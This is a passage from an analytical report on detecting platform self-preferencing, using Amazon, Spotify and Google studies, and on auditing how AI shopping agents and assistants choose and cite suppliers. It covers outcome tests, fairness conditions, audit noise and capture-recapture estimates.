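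Delivery labels are a harder case. In Jürgensmeier and Skiera's samples of best-selling products, Amazon's offers always came with Prime delivery, compared with about 40% of other sellers' offers. An auditor who controls for Prime treats the label as a quality that deserves a higher rank, which is reasonable if it only indicates fast delivery. But the Italian case was about who could get the label, and a test that controls for it would miss any advantage Amazon gained by restricting it.

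### A five-step test in three European stores

Jürgensmeier and Skiera turned the conditioning test into a general method:

1. Measure how strongly the platform recommends each offer.
2. List and measure the attributes that could affect the recommendation.
3. Define self-preferencing for the platform in question.
4. Separate attributes that may affect the recommendation, such as price, from those that may not, such as ownership.
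5. Estimate whether ownership still makes a difference after accounting for the permitted attributes.

For the first step, they measured a product's visibility across a whole store instead of its rank in single searches:

$$V_i = \sum_k N_k \, f(\text{rank}_{ki}),$$

where $N_k$ is the number of searches for term $k$ and $f$ is the chance that a shopper clicks on a result at that rank. Suppose a product holds a place that gets 20% of clicks for a term with 1,000 searches, and a place that gets 1% for a term with 10,000. Its visibility is 200 + 100 = 300. The researchers then expressed each product's figure as a share of the total for the store. The data came from about a million search terms a day. To choose the attributes, they used the list of ranking factors that EU law requires Amazon to publish, and checked it against a survey of 300 British shoppers.

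Their first study followed 2,276 products in Germany, France and the UK for 242 days in 2020 and 2021. The featured seller of each product was sometimes Amazon and sometimes another company. Comparing each product with itself kept differences between products from being mistaken for favouritism. In seven of eight samples, having Amazon as the featured seller had no statistically significant effect on visibility. In the eighth, French best-sellers were 4.9% more visible when Amazon was the featured seller.

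Some of these null results are more informative than others. For best-sellers in the three countries combined, the estimated advantage was 1.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4% to 8%, so a large effect is unlikely. For batteries, the estimate was 24%, but the sample had only 50 products. The interval ran from about −11% to 73%, which is compatible with no favouritism or a lot of it.

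The second study compared 749 Amazon Basics products with 2,478 close substitutes that other sellers offered under their own brands. After adjusting for observed qualities, the Amazon Basics products were 46% to 50% less visible than the substitutes in unsponsored results. Taken at face value, this means Amazon held its own brand back, perhaps to avoid criticism.

But before any adjustment, Amazon Basics products were only about 10% less visible on average. Most of the estimated disadvantage therefore seems to come from the controls. Amazon Basics products sold better than the substitutes and had 4.5 times as many reviews, so the regression predicts much higher visibility for them. They were also far more visible in sponsored results. If those placements produced some of the sales and reviews, the controls overstate the quality of Amazon's products, and the test understates any favouritism.

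Jürgensmeier and Skiera considered whether they had left out a relevant quality. They argue that only an unmeasured disadvantage of Amazon's products could overturn their result, and that such a disadvantage is unlikely given Amazon's reputation for service. An unmeasured advantage would have made Amazon's products look favoured, and their test showed little sign of that. This argument is sound for unmeasured qualities, but it doesn't address sales figures that already include the effects of past promotion.

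The American and European results are less contradictory than they look. Farronato and colleagues didn't control for sales, and they studied a different country in a different year. Any of these differences could explain why they found an advantage.

### Comparing sales at the same position

An outcome test uses what buyers do after they see the ranking. Suppose that, in third place, rivals' offers sell 8 per 1,000 views and the intermediary's own offers sell 5. If the intermediary ranks offers by expected sales, offers in the same place should sell about equally well. Its own offers sell less, so it probably placed them too high. The auditor doesn't need to know why buyers liked them less, so the data no longer has to record problems such as crushed boxes.

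The comparison needs plenty of sales. With 1,000 views for each group, 8 sales against 5 could easily be chance, but the same rates over 10,000 views each would give 80 against 50, which would be hard to explain by chance.

A test for favouritism also has to account for price. If the intermediary's offers cost $20 and rivals' cost $10, then 1,000 views bring in $100 from its own offers and $80 from rivals'. An intermediary that ranked all offers by revenue, regardless of owner, would have a reason to rank its own higher. Reimers and Waldfogel therefore compare sales at the same rank and price.

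They tried both tests on simulated markets in which they had set the true amount of favouritism. Each market had 50 products, and the ranking used one quality that the auditor could see and one they couldn't. The conditioning test gave the wrong answer about 22% of the time. When there was no favouritism, it was right in only 13% of cases. The outcome test was right in 98% of all cases, and when it was wrong, it had missed a small bias.

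In the simulation, the intermediary's products had an average rank of 14 both when it strongly favoured them and when it didn't favour them but they were much better in a way the auditor couldn't see. An auditor looking only at ranks and visible qualities could not tell these cases apart.

The simulation gave the outcome test ideal conditions, because the sales figures were exact and position affected every product equally. Reimers and Waldfogel also applied both tests to real rankings, with messier results:

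| Ranking | Group tested | Conditioning test | Outcome test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Kindle Daily Deal | Ebooks that Amazon published | 5.2 places too high | 42.9 places too high |
| Expedia hotel searches | Chain hotels | About 0.6 places too low | About 2 places too low |
| Spotify's New Music Friday | Songs from major labels | 1.2 places too high | 4.2 places too low |

The Kindle page lists about 50 ebooks a day. Amazon's own titles ranked higher on average (17.5, compared with 26.5 for the rest), but sold half as many copies as other titles at the same rank and price. The outcome test implies that nearly all of them belonged at the bottom. A fuller model of readers' choices and Amazon's ranking estimated the bias at 23.6 places. Both methods suggest that Amazon favoured its own titles, but they differ on how much. Even the evidence of favouritism has a weakness, because the sales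 figures are estimates that may not separate purchases from borrowing through Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service. Almost all of Amazon's titles are in Kindle Unlimited, but only some of the others are.

Expedia owns no hotels, so that case only illustrates the method. Major labels do own part of Spotify. Their songs ranked higher than their measured features warranted, but people also streamed them more than other songs at the same rank. An auditor could take the first result as evidence that Spotify favoured the labels, or the second as evidence that it held them back. The outcome test, which compares streams at the same rank, is usually the better guide, but only if the streams came from the playlist. If the labels also promoted the songs on radio, for example, that could explain some of the extra streams.

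Advertising on Amazon causes the same difficulty, so Jürgensmeier and Skiera accounted for sponsored visibility in an outcome test on their own data. They found no favouritism towards Amazon in any sample. The large disadvantage that the conditioning test had found for Amazon Basics remained only in France. The outcome test is stronger evidence than their main result because it uses sales as the outcome rather than as a control.

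### Why averages can mislead

Favouritism means that an intermediary applies a lower standard to its own offers. The best evidence of it is the marginal offer, the weakest one the intermediary accepts for a given place. An outcome test normally compares the averages of all the offers that got the place, but these averages can differ even when the standard is the same.

Suppose an intermediary gives a "top choice" badge to every offer it expects to sell at least 5 per 1,000 views. This table compares that policy with one that sets a lower bar of 3 for its own offers:

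| Policy | Rivals' offers with a badge | Own offers with a badge | Average sales, rivals and own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same bar for everyone | Half sell 5, half sell 11 | All sell 5 | 8 and 5 |
| Lower bar for own offers | Half sell 5, half sell 11 | Half sell 3, half sell 13 | 8 and 8 |

The first policy treats everyone equally but looks like favouritism. The second is favouritism, but the intermediary's few excellent products hide it. An auditor who compared only the offers that barely qualified would judge both policies correctly, finding 5 against 5 under the first and 5 against 3 under the second.

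The problem is smaller in the middle of a long list, where the offers just above and below limit how good or bad an offer is likely to be. It is greater for badges, first place and the first page as a whole, where an offer can be far better than it needed to be. Finding the marginal offers usually requires the intermediary's own scores, or cases in which a small price change moved an offer into or out of a place.

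### Measuring a change in favouritism

An auditor can partly separate favouritism from quality by checking how rankings change when the intermediary's incentives change. *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act* (Waldfogel, 2024) examined more than 8 million search results from 22 Amazon sites. After adjustment for basic product characteristics, Amazon's products ranked an average of 24 places higher than others. Shortly after the EU designated Amazon a gatekeeper in September 2023, that advantage fell from 30 places to 20, while other major brands' positions stayed the same.

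If unseen quality was worth 15 places both before and after the designation, favouritism fell from 15 places to 5. If quality was worth 5 places, favouritism fell from 25 to 15. Either way, the drop is 10 places. As Waldfogel explains, the before-and-after comparison works as long as unseen quality doesn't change abruptly, and product quality is unlikely to have collapsed across Amazon's brands within weeks.

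The timing suggests that Amazon had been placing its products higher than it was willing to defend under the new law. It doesn't prove that the earlier ranking was unfair, since Amazon might have pushed good products down to be safe. It also doesn't show how much of the remaining 20 places was favouritism. The ranking changed outside Europe too, so an auditor couldn't have used other countries as an unaffected comparison.

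### When favouritism does not hurt shoppers

Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025) later studied bias and harm together in a field experiment, reported in *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*. They recruited frequent Amazon shoppers in the United States and used a browser extension to hide Amazon's brands from some of them. From people's choices, they estimated how appealing each product was, including appeal that its visible features didn't explain.

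Amazon's brands ranked about six places higher than products with the same visible features. When the researchers also accounted for unseen quality, the advantage was still about five places. Unseen quality therefore explained only about one of the six places, which supports the researchers' earlier finding of favouritism.

But in a simulation that moved Amazon's brands down five places, shoppers were slightly worse off, with consumer surplus falling by 0.26%. This is because tastes vary. Suppose one shopper in ten strongly prefers an Amazon brand and would lose $10 by missing it, while the other nine prefer something else. If the brand comes first, the nine each lose 20 cents' worth of effort skipping it, or $1.80 in total. If it comes lower down and the tenth shopper misses it half the time, the expected loss is $5. A ranking based on average appeal would therefore put the brand too low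 for the group as a whole.

Removing Amazon's brands altogether reduced consumer surplus more, by 5.4%, or 17 cents per search. Other sellers' price increases caused about a tenth of that loss. Fradkin, one of the three researchers, joined Amazon in August 2025, after the team completed the research.

The simulations cover only the short run. Prices could adjust, but sellers could not enter the market, leave it or improve their products. In *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power*, Franck and Peitz (2026) warn that leaving out these changes can even reverse the estimated effect on welfare. If favouritism discourages a rival from launching a better product, shoppers lose a benefit that no experiment with today's products can measure. In *Recommender systems and competitive harm*, Pires et al. (2025) summarise models by the economist Motta in which self-preferencing can reduce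 total welfare even if the platform isn't indispensable to sellers.

Franck and Peitz separate four questions that a single estimate of bias tends to mix together: how visible each offer is and how much that affects choices, which alternative ranking to compare with, why the platform treated offers differently, and whether this caused the alleged harm. The Amazon studies provide reasonable evidence on the first question but less on motive. Among the Amazon search studies here, only the 2025 experiment estimates the effect on shoppers.

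### Haupt's fairness condition

A ban on self-preferencing needs a rule for when a product's ownership may affect its ranking. The simplest rule would forbid the ranking formula from using ownership. *The Self-Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision* (Haupt, 2026) draws on research on algorithmic discrimination to argue that this rule is inadequate. The formula could still use something that closely tracks ownership, such as whether a product ships from the intermediary's warehouse. The rule could also be too strict, because buyers may prefer the intermediary's product for good reasons that its other listed features don't capture.

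Haupt proposes that ownership may affect an offer's rank only through a prediction of how buyers would respond. In symbols,

$$A_i \perp R_i \mid Y'_i, C_i,$$

where $A_i$ indicates whether the intermediary owns offer $i$, $R_i$ is its rank, $Y'_i$ is the set of predicted results for the offer at each possible rank, and $C_i$ describes the competing offers. The symbol $\perp$ means that, once the predictions and the competition are fixed, knowing who owns the offer tells an auditor nothing more about its rank. If Supplier 4 and a rival would each sell 8 per 1,000 views in first place and 5 in second, they must have the same chance of coming first.

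The predictions have to be causal, meaning they must be right about what would happen if the intermediary moved the offer. Ordinary sales records can't establish this because good offers already sit near the top. Haupt prefers to randomise the order for a tiny share of traffic, such as 0.01%, which would be 10,000 searches a day on a service that handles 100 million.

The intermediary would also publish how closely each feature correlates with ownership. Features whose correlation exceeds a set limit could be used in the prediction but not directly in the ranking. A warehouse label could then raise an offer's rank only as far as it made buyers more likely to choose that offer. The condition must hold everywhere the intermediary steers buyers, so a fair search page would not make up for an unfair choice of featured offer.

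Haupt's condition can also expose a formula that suits the owner without mentioning ownership. Franck and Peitz describe a simple scoring rule,

$$s_i = v_i - \alpha p_i,$$

where $v_i$ is what the offer is worth to the user, $p_i$ is its price and $\alpha$ is the weight on price. Suppose the intermediary's product is worth $30 and costs $20, while a rival's is worth $25 and costs $12. With $\alpha = 1$, the rival wins by 13 to 10. With $\alpha = 0$, the intermediary wins by 30 to 25. An intermediary whose products are expensive could choose $\alpha = 0$ for everyone. A test that controls for price would miss this. Under Haupt's condition, the auditor would see the intermediary's offers ranking above rivals' offers with equal or better predicted sales.

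The proposal has weaknesses as a legal test. The intermediary passes if a statistical test does not reject the hypothesis of no favouritism, which is more likely when the sample is small or noisy. A regulator could instead set the largest acceptable gap and require evidence that the true gap is smaller. Also, the European Commission did not ask whether users preferred Google's services when it applied the Digital Markets Act to Google, so a gatekeeper might meet Haupt's condition and still break the law.

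### When agents do the buying

Outcome tests rely on buyers' choices to reveal which offers are better, but an AI agent's choices may not reveal this. In the extreme case, an agent always buys whatever is ranked first, so the intermediary's offers and rivals' offers sell equally well in first place, however bad they are. An outcome test would then show no favouritism, even if the intermediary favoured its own offers, because the sales contain no information about quality.

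Endorsements can reverse the test's result. In the ACES shop experiments, an "Overall Pick" tag multiplied the odds of Claude Sonnet 4 choosing a product by about 2.9. If the intermediary puts a similar badge on its own offers, those that would have made 5 sales per 1,000 views make about 14. Rivals' offers make only 8, so the test suggests that the intermediary ranked its own offers too low. An auditor can correct for this by counting the badge as part of an offer's prominence and comparing only offers that have a badge.

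A trusted name is harder to correct for. If agents prefer the intermediary's brand, as they preferred certain sites in Song and colleagues' tests, its offers will sell well wherever it ranks them. A high rank for those offers would then satisfy Haupt's condition if the prediction is about sales, even though the user might be better off with another product.

Pooling sales from different agents can also create a false appearance of bias. In ACES, GPT-4.1 was over three times as likely as Claude Sonnet 4 to buy an equally attractive product in the top left corner. If rivals' offers appeared in that corner for GPT-4.1 and the intermediary's appeared there for Claude, the intermediary's offers would sell less than a third as well there despite being equally good. An auditor therefore has to compare sales within each model, and start a new comparison when a model changes.

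Haupt extends the condition to agents that favour their developer's partners. The ranking becomes the agent's proposal to the user, and ownership becomes any link between the agent's provider and a merchant. Such a link may influence the agent only by changing the predicted benefit to the user. This applies to which merchants the agent considers, which pages it opens and what it puts in the cart. The condition focuses on the right outcome, but someone still has to measure that benefit without relying on the agent's own choices.

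Returns, late deliveries and complaints are possible measures, because they come from the user after the purchase. If users returned 50 of every 1,000 orders from the intermediary's own sellers, but only 20 of every 1,000 from rivals in the same position, that would be evidence of favouritism even if agents bought from both equally often. But these measures only capture problems that users notice. The baker who bought good boxes from Supplier 4 would have no reason to return them, even though they cost $150 too much.

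## What can an auditor learn from outside the system?

An auditor without access to an intermediary's records can still send requests, save the results and compare them. This is often enough to show that a discovery layer treats some offers or users differently, and it can show which part of the results changes an agent's choice, but it rarely reveals the intermediary's motive. Statistical tests for favouritism use the same saved results, so a flaw in how the auditor collects them also affects the tests.

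### Five audit designs

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) sets out five audit designs adapted from the 1970s housing audits that US government economists developed to measure racial discrimination by landlords.

| Design | What the auditor does | What it can show | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | Reads the ranking program | Which factors the ranking uses | Needs cooperation or a legal order |
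| User survey | Asks people what they saw, or collects their screens | What real users see | Can't establish the cause of a difference |
| Scraping | Sends many requests by program | What the layer returns to anyone who asks | May break the law or the site's terms |
| Simulated users | Runs accounts that differ in one feature | Whether that feature changes the results | Has the same legal risks, and involves deception |
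| Recruited users | Has people run set searches | How results differ between real people | Costs more and takes longer |

The 1984 rules for airline reservation systems gave anyone the right to request the ranking criteria and their weights. Reviewing the code seems like the most direct method, but a program's behaviour also depends on the data it receives. Code can also be hard to interpret. Reddit published most of its ranking code, and expert programmers still disagreed in public about what one part of it did.

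A survey depends on people's memories unless software records what they see, as Farronato and colleagues' browser extension did on Amazon. Even with good records, the auditor can't tell whether two people saw different results because of who they are or what they did earlier. Simulated users solve this problem because the auditor decides how their accounts differ.

Scraping and simulated users carry the most legal risk. One of Sandvig's co-authors received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Amazon later used against Perplexity. Paying a person to run the same searches was much safer, which is partly why Sandvig and colleagues considered recruited users the most promising design. The Ninth Circuit found in a preliminary ruling that the user, rather than Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. This may have lowered the risk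 for auditors who use agents, but a site's terms can still forbid automated queries.

A simulated user normally has to pass for a person, but not when the auditor is studying what AI agents see, because those users are programs too. The auditor still needs to give the test agent the same settings and permissions as customers' agents, and an intermediary that recognises the auditor could return cleaner results than it gives them.

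### Separating a real difference from noise

Two people who run the same search can get different results even if the search engine isn't treating them differently. TechRadar's *Google search results are personalized even when incognito, study finds* describes a study in which 92% of participants saw a unique set of results for "vaccinations". The figure was the same when they were logged out or browsing privately, so their accounts probably explained little of the variation. Google responded that results can change by the minute.

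Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues, in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, developed a way to remove much of this noise. In autumn 2012, they ran Google searches from accounts that were identical except for one feature, such as age or location, with these controls:

| Source of noise | Control |
|---|---|
| The search index keeps changing | All accounts send the same query at the same moment |
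| Data centres hold different versions of the index | All queries go to one Google address |
| Results depend on location | All accounts use neighbouring internet addresses, unless location is the feature under test |
| One search affects the next | Each account waits 11 minutes between queries |
| Google's programming interface may return different results | Queries go through the ordinary web page |
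| Google runs random experiments on its users | One account has an identical copy |

The waiting time came from a test. After a search for "hawaii", a search for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters also brought up a result about Hawaii. This effect disappeared after about 10 minutes.

The identical copy, called a control account, measures whatever noise remains. If $D$ is the share of results that differ between two accounts, the effect of a feature is

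$$D(\text{test, control}) - D(\text{control, copy of control}).$$

Hannak and colleagues also applied this method to real people. They paid 200 users $2 each to run 80 searches, while two new accounts ran every search at the same time. The users' results differed from a new account's 11.7 percentage points more often than the two new accounts' results differed from each other. This figure is a lower bound because the searches used an unencrypted connection, on which Google switched off some personalisation.

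In the tests with simulated users, only location and being logged in had a measurable effect, while age, gender, browser and past searches had none. During the study, Google mistakenly treated 9 of 22 rented machines in Virginia as though they were in Britain. If all the test accounts had been on those machines and all the controls elsewhere, the study would have found a large effect unrelated to the feature under test.

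The sources that AI assistants cite vary much more. Researchers often measure this with the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. Two lists of four suppliers that share three have an overlap of 3/5, or 60%.

Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, put each of 50 health questions to GPT-5.4 three times through ChatGPT and three times through OpenAI's API, the interface other software uses to call the model. The websites cited in two answers to the same question overlapped by 39% when both answers came by the same route, and by 29.8% when they came by different routes. Changing the route therefore added only about 9 points to the 61% mismatch found when a question was repeated by the same route. An auditor who asked each question only once per route would see a mismatch of about 70% and might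 attribute all of it to the route.

### How many queries an audit needs

Suppose an auditor suspects that a discovery layer puts its owner's offer first more often when an agent asks than when a person does. If the true rates are 50% and 40%, the number of queries needed in each group is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.5)}{(0.5-0.4)^2} \approx 385.$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. To detect a rise from 40% to 45%, the auditor would need about 1,530 queries per group. With an 11-minute wait between queries, a single account would take almost three days to send 385.

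These calculations assume independent results, but answers to the same question tend to be alike. If the auditor instead asked 77 questions five times each, and the correlation between repeats was 0.5, the 385 queries would be worth only about 128 independent ones. Repeats help measure noise, but they don't replace a wide range of questions.

An auditor who tests many product types separately must also allow for chance findings. If a layer favours nobody, 20 tests at the 5% level will produce one false alarm on average.

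### Auditing the agent and the discovery layer together

If an agent keeps buying from the intermediary's own supplier, the cause could be the options it received, their order or the agent's own preferences. An auditor can separate these causes in three steps:

1. Save exactly what the layer returned, including the order, descriptions and labels, and record what the agent chose.
2. Give the agent the same candidate set again in different orders, so that each option appears equally often in every position. This is the shuffle test.
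3. Give the agent a different candidate set, such as one that an independent adviser would recommend, and shuffle that too.

The auditor has to reuse the saved results because a new request to the layer could return different options. The auditor also has to run each step many times, since an agent may choose differently from the same list. Song and colleagues reduced this variation by fixing the settings that control randomness in the models' answers.

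The following numbers are invented. The company that runs the baker's discovery layer owns Supplier 4, which charges $150 more than Supplier 1 for equally good boxes. The layer leaves out Suppliers 1 and 2 and puts Supplier 4 first. The auditor measures how often the agent chooses Supplier 4:

| Candidate set | Supplier 4 first, the rest by price | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| The layer's: Suppliers 3, 4, 5 and 6 | 60% | 35% |
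| The adviser's: Suppliers 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 25% | 15% |

With the layer's own list, the agent chooses Supplier 4 in 60% of cases. An agent that saw the whole market and served the baker perfectly would never choose it, so all 60 points need explaining. Shuffling the list removes 25 points, so those are due to the order. Switching to the adviser's set removes another 20, which are due to the set. The last 15 points come from the agent, which still sometimes picks the most expensive of four equally good suppliers when position gives that supplier no advantage. It may favor the supplier's name or give too little weight to price because the baker never mentioned it.

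How the points divide between set and order depends on which one the auditor changes first. If the auditor changes the set first, the set accounts for 35 points and the order for 10. The two causes reinforce each other here, because first place helps Supplier 4 more when the cheapest suppliers are missing. The auditor can average the two calculations, which gives 27.5 points for the set and 17.5 for the order. The auditor should also report all four percentages. The agent's 15 points are the same either way.

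Auditors need to handle labels separately. Suppose the layer gave Supplier 4 a "top choice" badge, and the auditor copied it into the adviser's list. Any effect of the badge would then look like the agent's own preference. The adviser's list should therefore use neutral descriptions, and the auditor could measure the badge's effect with an extra run that removes only the badge.

Averages over shuffled lists can also hide what an agent is doing. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, shopping agents chose the first of two products in 56.3% of 14,976 trials. If an auditor balanced the order, an agent that always chose the first product would pick each one half the time. It would seem to have no preference, even though it never compared them. The auditor can detect this by checking the results for each order separately.

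*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) separates choices that stay the same when the two options swap order from those that change. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions over human-written ones in 83% of the choices that stayed the same, but in only 63% of all trials, because position often decided the choice. Averaging over shuffled orders can therefore make a real preference look weaker than it is.

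The three-step test works only if the auditor can place a saved list between the discovery layer and the agent. That is possible with an agent the auditor builds or controls, but not in the ChatGPT app, where OpenAI runs both the search and the model. Even the first step can be incomplete. OpenAI's API lists both the pages its search returned and the pages the answer cites, while Google's Gemini API lists only the sources for the answer. An auditor using Gemini can't tell whether a missing supplier was absent from the search results or left out by the model.

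### Two audits of AI assistants

Two audits published in 2026 examined what AI assistants recommend. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) used 117 product questions that people had typed into chatbots. The researchers asked each question three times through each of five channels: the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, both companies' APIs, and Google Search, which sometimes shows an AI Overview. They used logged-out browser sessions with Dutch internet addresses. The 1,755 attempts produced only 1,536 responses, mainly because the researchers could recover an AI Overview for just 134 of the 351 Google searches.

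| | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a product in the first person, such as "my pick" | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Overlap in products when asked again | 18% | 29% | 42% |
| Overlap in cited websites when asked again | 26% | 30% | 46% |

The measured product overlaps are probably too low, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. Still, ChatGPT's recommendations differed from one run to the next about as much as they differed from those in AI Overviews. If the researchers had collected only one answer from each service, this run-to-run variation would have looked like a difference between the services.

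Repeating the same question also brought up new sources. ChatGPT cited an average of 2.65 different websites per question after one request and 5.56 after three. A shop's absence from one answer is therefore weak evidence that the assistant excludes it.

The researchers did not test whether OpenAI or Google favoured its advertisers or partners. Their audit is most useful for showing how much ordinary variation such a test would have to account for.

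*Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026) looked for preferences that persist across many questions. It covered ten topics, from hotel chains to wine regions, and nine types of user, such as people on a budget or those who care about the environment. GPT-4o generated 23 questions for each combination of topic and user type, 2,070 in total. In March 2025, the researchers asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 these questions, in English and from Sweden, and extracted the top five recommendations from each answer. They repeated each topic five times to check that the results were stable.

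Samsung was among the top five in 91% to 100% of answers about smartphones, depending on the model, and Tesla in 89% to 92% of answers about electric cars. On average across the ten topics, each model included its most frequent choice in 70% to 76% of answers.

The models also tended to favour American options. GPT-4o recommended American hotel chains about 3.2 times as often as European ones, and American electric cars about 2.4 times as often as Asian ones. DeepSeek had a weaker preference overall, and recommended European cities for weekend trips about 2.7 times as often as American cities. Rienecker and colleagues write that the ratios for GPT-4o and Gemini approach or exceed 7 to 1 in all their comparisons, but their tables contradict this.

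These preferences may have causes other than steering. Three competing companies' models had many of the same favourites, which suggests shared influences such as training data rather than one company's commercial interests. Gemini's favourite phone brand was Samsung, even though Google sells its own phones. Some of the American tilt may also come from asking the questions in English. Gemini and DeepSeek recommended the US network Verizon in more than 85% of answers about telecommunication services, even though the questions came from Sweden, probably because the models treated English as a sign that the user was American.

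The audit recorded only final answers, so it can't show how much of a preference came from the model and how much from any search results the model may have used. The researchers compared the recommendations with market and ranking data, but neither is a good measure of what suits a particular user. The best-selling running shoe may be wrong for someone with wide feet. The models tested were also well out of date by the time the study appeared.

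The two audits measured different kinds of consistency. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues compared individual answers to the same question and found that they varied a lot. Rienecker and colleagues counted how often each brand appeared across 207 questions on a topic and found that the totals barely changed between repetitions. An assistant could recommend different laptops each time it answers and still recommend Dell in most of its answers. Steering could similarly have an effect that is too small to see in one answer but large across thousands of purchases.

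### Why programming interfaces can give different results

Auditors often use APIs because they are cheap and easy to automate. But an assistant's app adds things the API may not, such as hidden instructions, its own search settings, personal information and filters on the answer. The company may also send some requests to a different model without saying so.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues compared the website and the API by sending each question to the API a fraction of a second after the website answered. The sites they cited overlapped by only 12.0% for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini, well below the overlap between repeated runs on either route.

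The types of website also differed. ChatGPT's API cited manufacturers such as Nvidia and Asus more often, while the ChatGPT website cited more technology publications. An auditor who relied on the API might overstate how often ChatGPT's users see manufacturers cited. With Gemini, YouTube was 44 percentage points more likely to appear among the API's sources than among the website's.

API and app results can differ for reasons other than web search. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, gave the same test questions to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through the API and the app. They turned off web search where they could, and otherwise told the model not to use it. The systems still scored an average of 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. Their rankings could also change. On one reasoning test, Claude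 Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by 5.1 points through the API but scored slightly lower than Haiku through the app.

Wang and colleagues then tried to recreate the apps by adding publicly circulated copies of their hidden instructions to the API requests. This made the API's answers about as variable as the apps', but the average absolute gap in accuracy barely changed, from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The copies may have been incomplete or out of date, and the researchers couldn't confirm that the apps and the API used exactly the same version of each model. An auditor therefore can't assume that copying an app's known settings will reproduce what its users see.

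Results from either route can also go out of date, because companies update models without announcing it, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out.

The right route to test depends on the user. If a bakery chain's purchasing software calls a model and a search service through their APIs, the auditor should test that combination, because the chain's agent receives the API results. For a baker who shops in the ChatGPT app, the auditor has to test the app itself, which is slower and may break the app's terms of service.

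## What does asking several sources reveal, and what does it miss?

Multi-source querying means sending the same request to several discovery layers and comparing or merging the results. If the baker's agent gets four box suppliers from one service, it cannot tell whether that service left out a cheaper one. If a second service lists the missing Supplier 1, the baker can buy from that supplier, whatever the reason for the omission. An agent can use this safeguard on every purchase, and an auditor can use it to look for steering without seeing any intermediary's records, but neither use works if all the sources have the same gaps.

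### Other search engines as the standard

To call one list biased, an auditor needs a fair list to compare it with. *Measuring search engine bias* (Mowshowitz and Kawaguchi, 2005) uses a group of search engines for this, measuring how far the web addresses one engine returns depart from those the whole group returns. In an example from *Bias on the Web*, a search engine that leaves out certain refrigerator brands is biased if other engines include them, even if every page it returns is relevant.

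One simple way to score the departure is to count how many sources return each supplier, and then take one minus the cosine similarity between those counts and a single source's list. Suppose source A returns Suppliers 2 to 5, while B and C both return Suppliers 1 to 4. The counts for Suppliers 1 to 5 are 2, 3, 3, 3 and 1, so A's score is

$$1 - \frac{3+3+3+1}{\sqrt{4}\,\sqrt{32}} \approx 0.12,$$

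compared with 0.03 for B and C. A stands out because it left out Supplier 1. But if A were the only source that listed Supplier 1, and B and C had both listed Supplier 5 instead, A would again score 0.12 and the other two 0.03. The score shows which source is unusual, and the unusual source may be the one that serves the baker best.

In *Are Search Engines Biased?* (2021), Maillé, Maudet and colleagues applied the same idea to 13 search engines and 767 popular search terms. They scored each page by its visibility across all the engines, then used a statistical test for outliers to flag engines that departed sharply from the rest. Google gave YouTube, which it owns, less visibility than any other engine did, which counts against the common suspicion that Google favors its own services. Google's separate video search may explain this result. The study also covered only ordinary results, so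 it would have missed the boxes that led to the European fines.

### Estimating how much a source leaves out

Comparing two lists can also give an estimate of how many options neither contains. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose source A returns 60 box suppliers, source B returns 50, and 30 appear in both. A therefore has 30 of B's 50, or 60%. If B's list is a fair sample of the market, A has about 60% of the whole market too, and the total is

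$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_A \times n_B}{n_{AB}} = \frac{60 \times 50}{30} = 100.$$

The two sources list 80 different suppliers between them, so about 20 are missing from both. An agent that asks both sources would miss a fifth of the market, compared with two-fifths if it asked only A.

The same lists can reveal favouritism. Say A's owner controls 20 of the suppliers on B's list, and the other 30 are rivals. A shows 18 of the owner's 20 (90%) but only 12 of the 30 rivals (40%). If ownership made no difference, a gap this large in the owner's favour would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times, so it points to selective omission.

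There could still be an innocent reason. The owner's suppliers might send A their product data directly, while A has to find rivals by crawling the web. Or the owner's suppliers might be better known. A third source that owns no suppliers can help test the second explanation. If it also lists about 90% of the owner's suppliers and 40% of the rivals, the rivals are probably harder to find.

The auditor can then search A for the 18 missing rivals by name. Bharat and Broder, in *A technique for measuring the relative size and overlap*, used a similar check in 1997 to see whether a search engine had indexed a page. They searched for about eight of the page's most distinctive words and looked for the page in the results. If searching by name finds a rival, A has indexed it but did not return it for the original request. If the search finds nothing, the rival probably never became eligible.

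### Why the estimate is usually too low

The formula assumes that each source is equally likely to list any supplier, and that being listed in one source doesn't affect a supplier's chance of being listed in the other. A's favouritism would not by itself distort the estimate. If B lists half of the owner's suppliers and half of the rivals, the market has about 40 of the owner's suppliers and 60 rivals. A lists 90% of the 40 and 40% of the 60, for a total of 60 suppliers, as before.

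The estimate is too low when both sources favour the same suppliers. Bharat and Broder point out that two search engines may start crawling from the same pages, or receive submissions from the same site owners. Suppose the market has 200 suppliers, 40 of them well known. A lists 32 of the well-known suppliers and 28 of the obscure ones, while B lists 32 and 18. Even if they choose independently within each group, they will share about 29 suppliers. The formula then gives a total of about 103, so A seems to cover 58% of the market but actually covers 30%.

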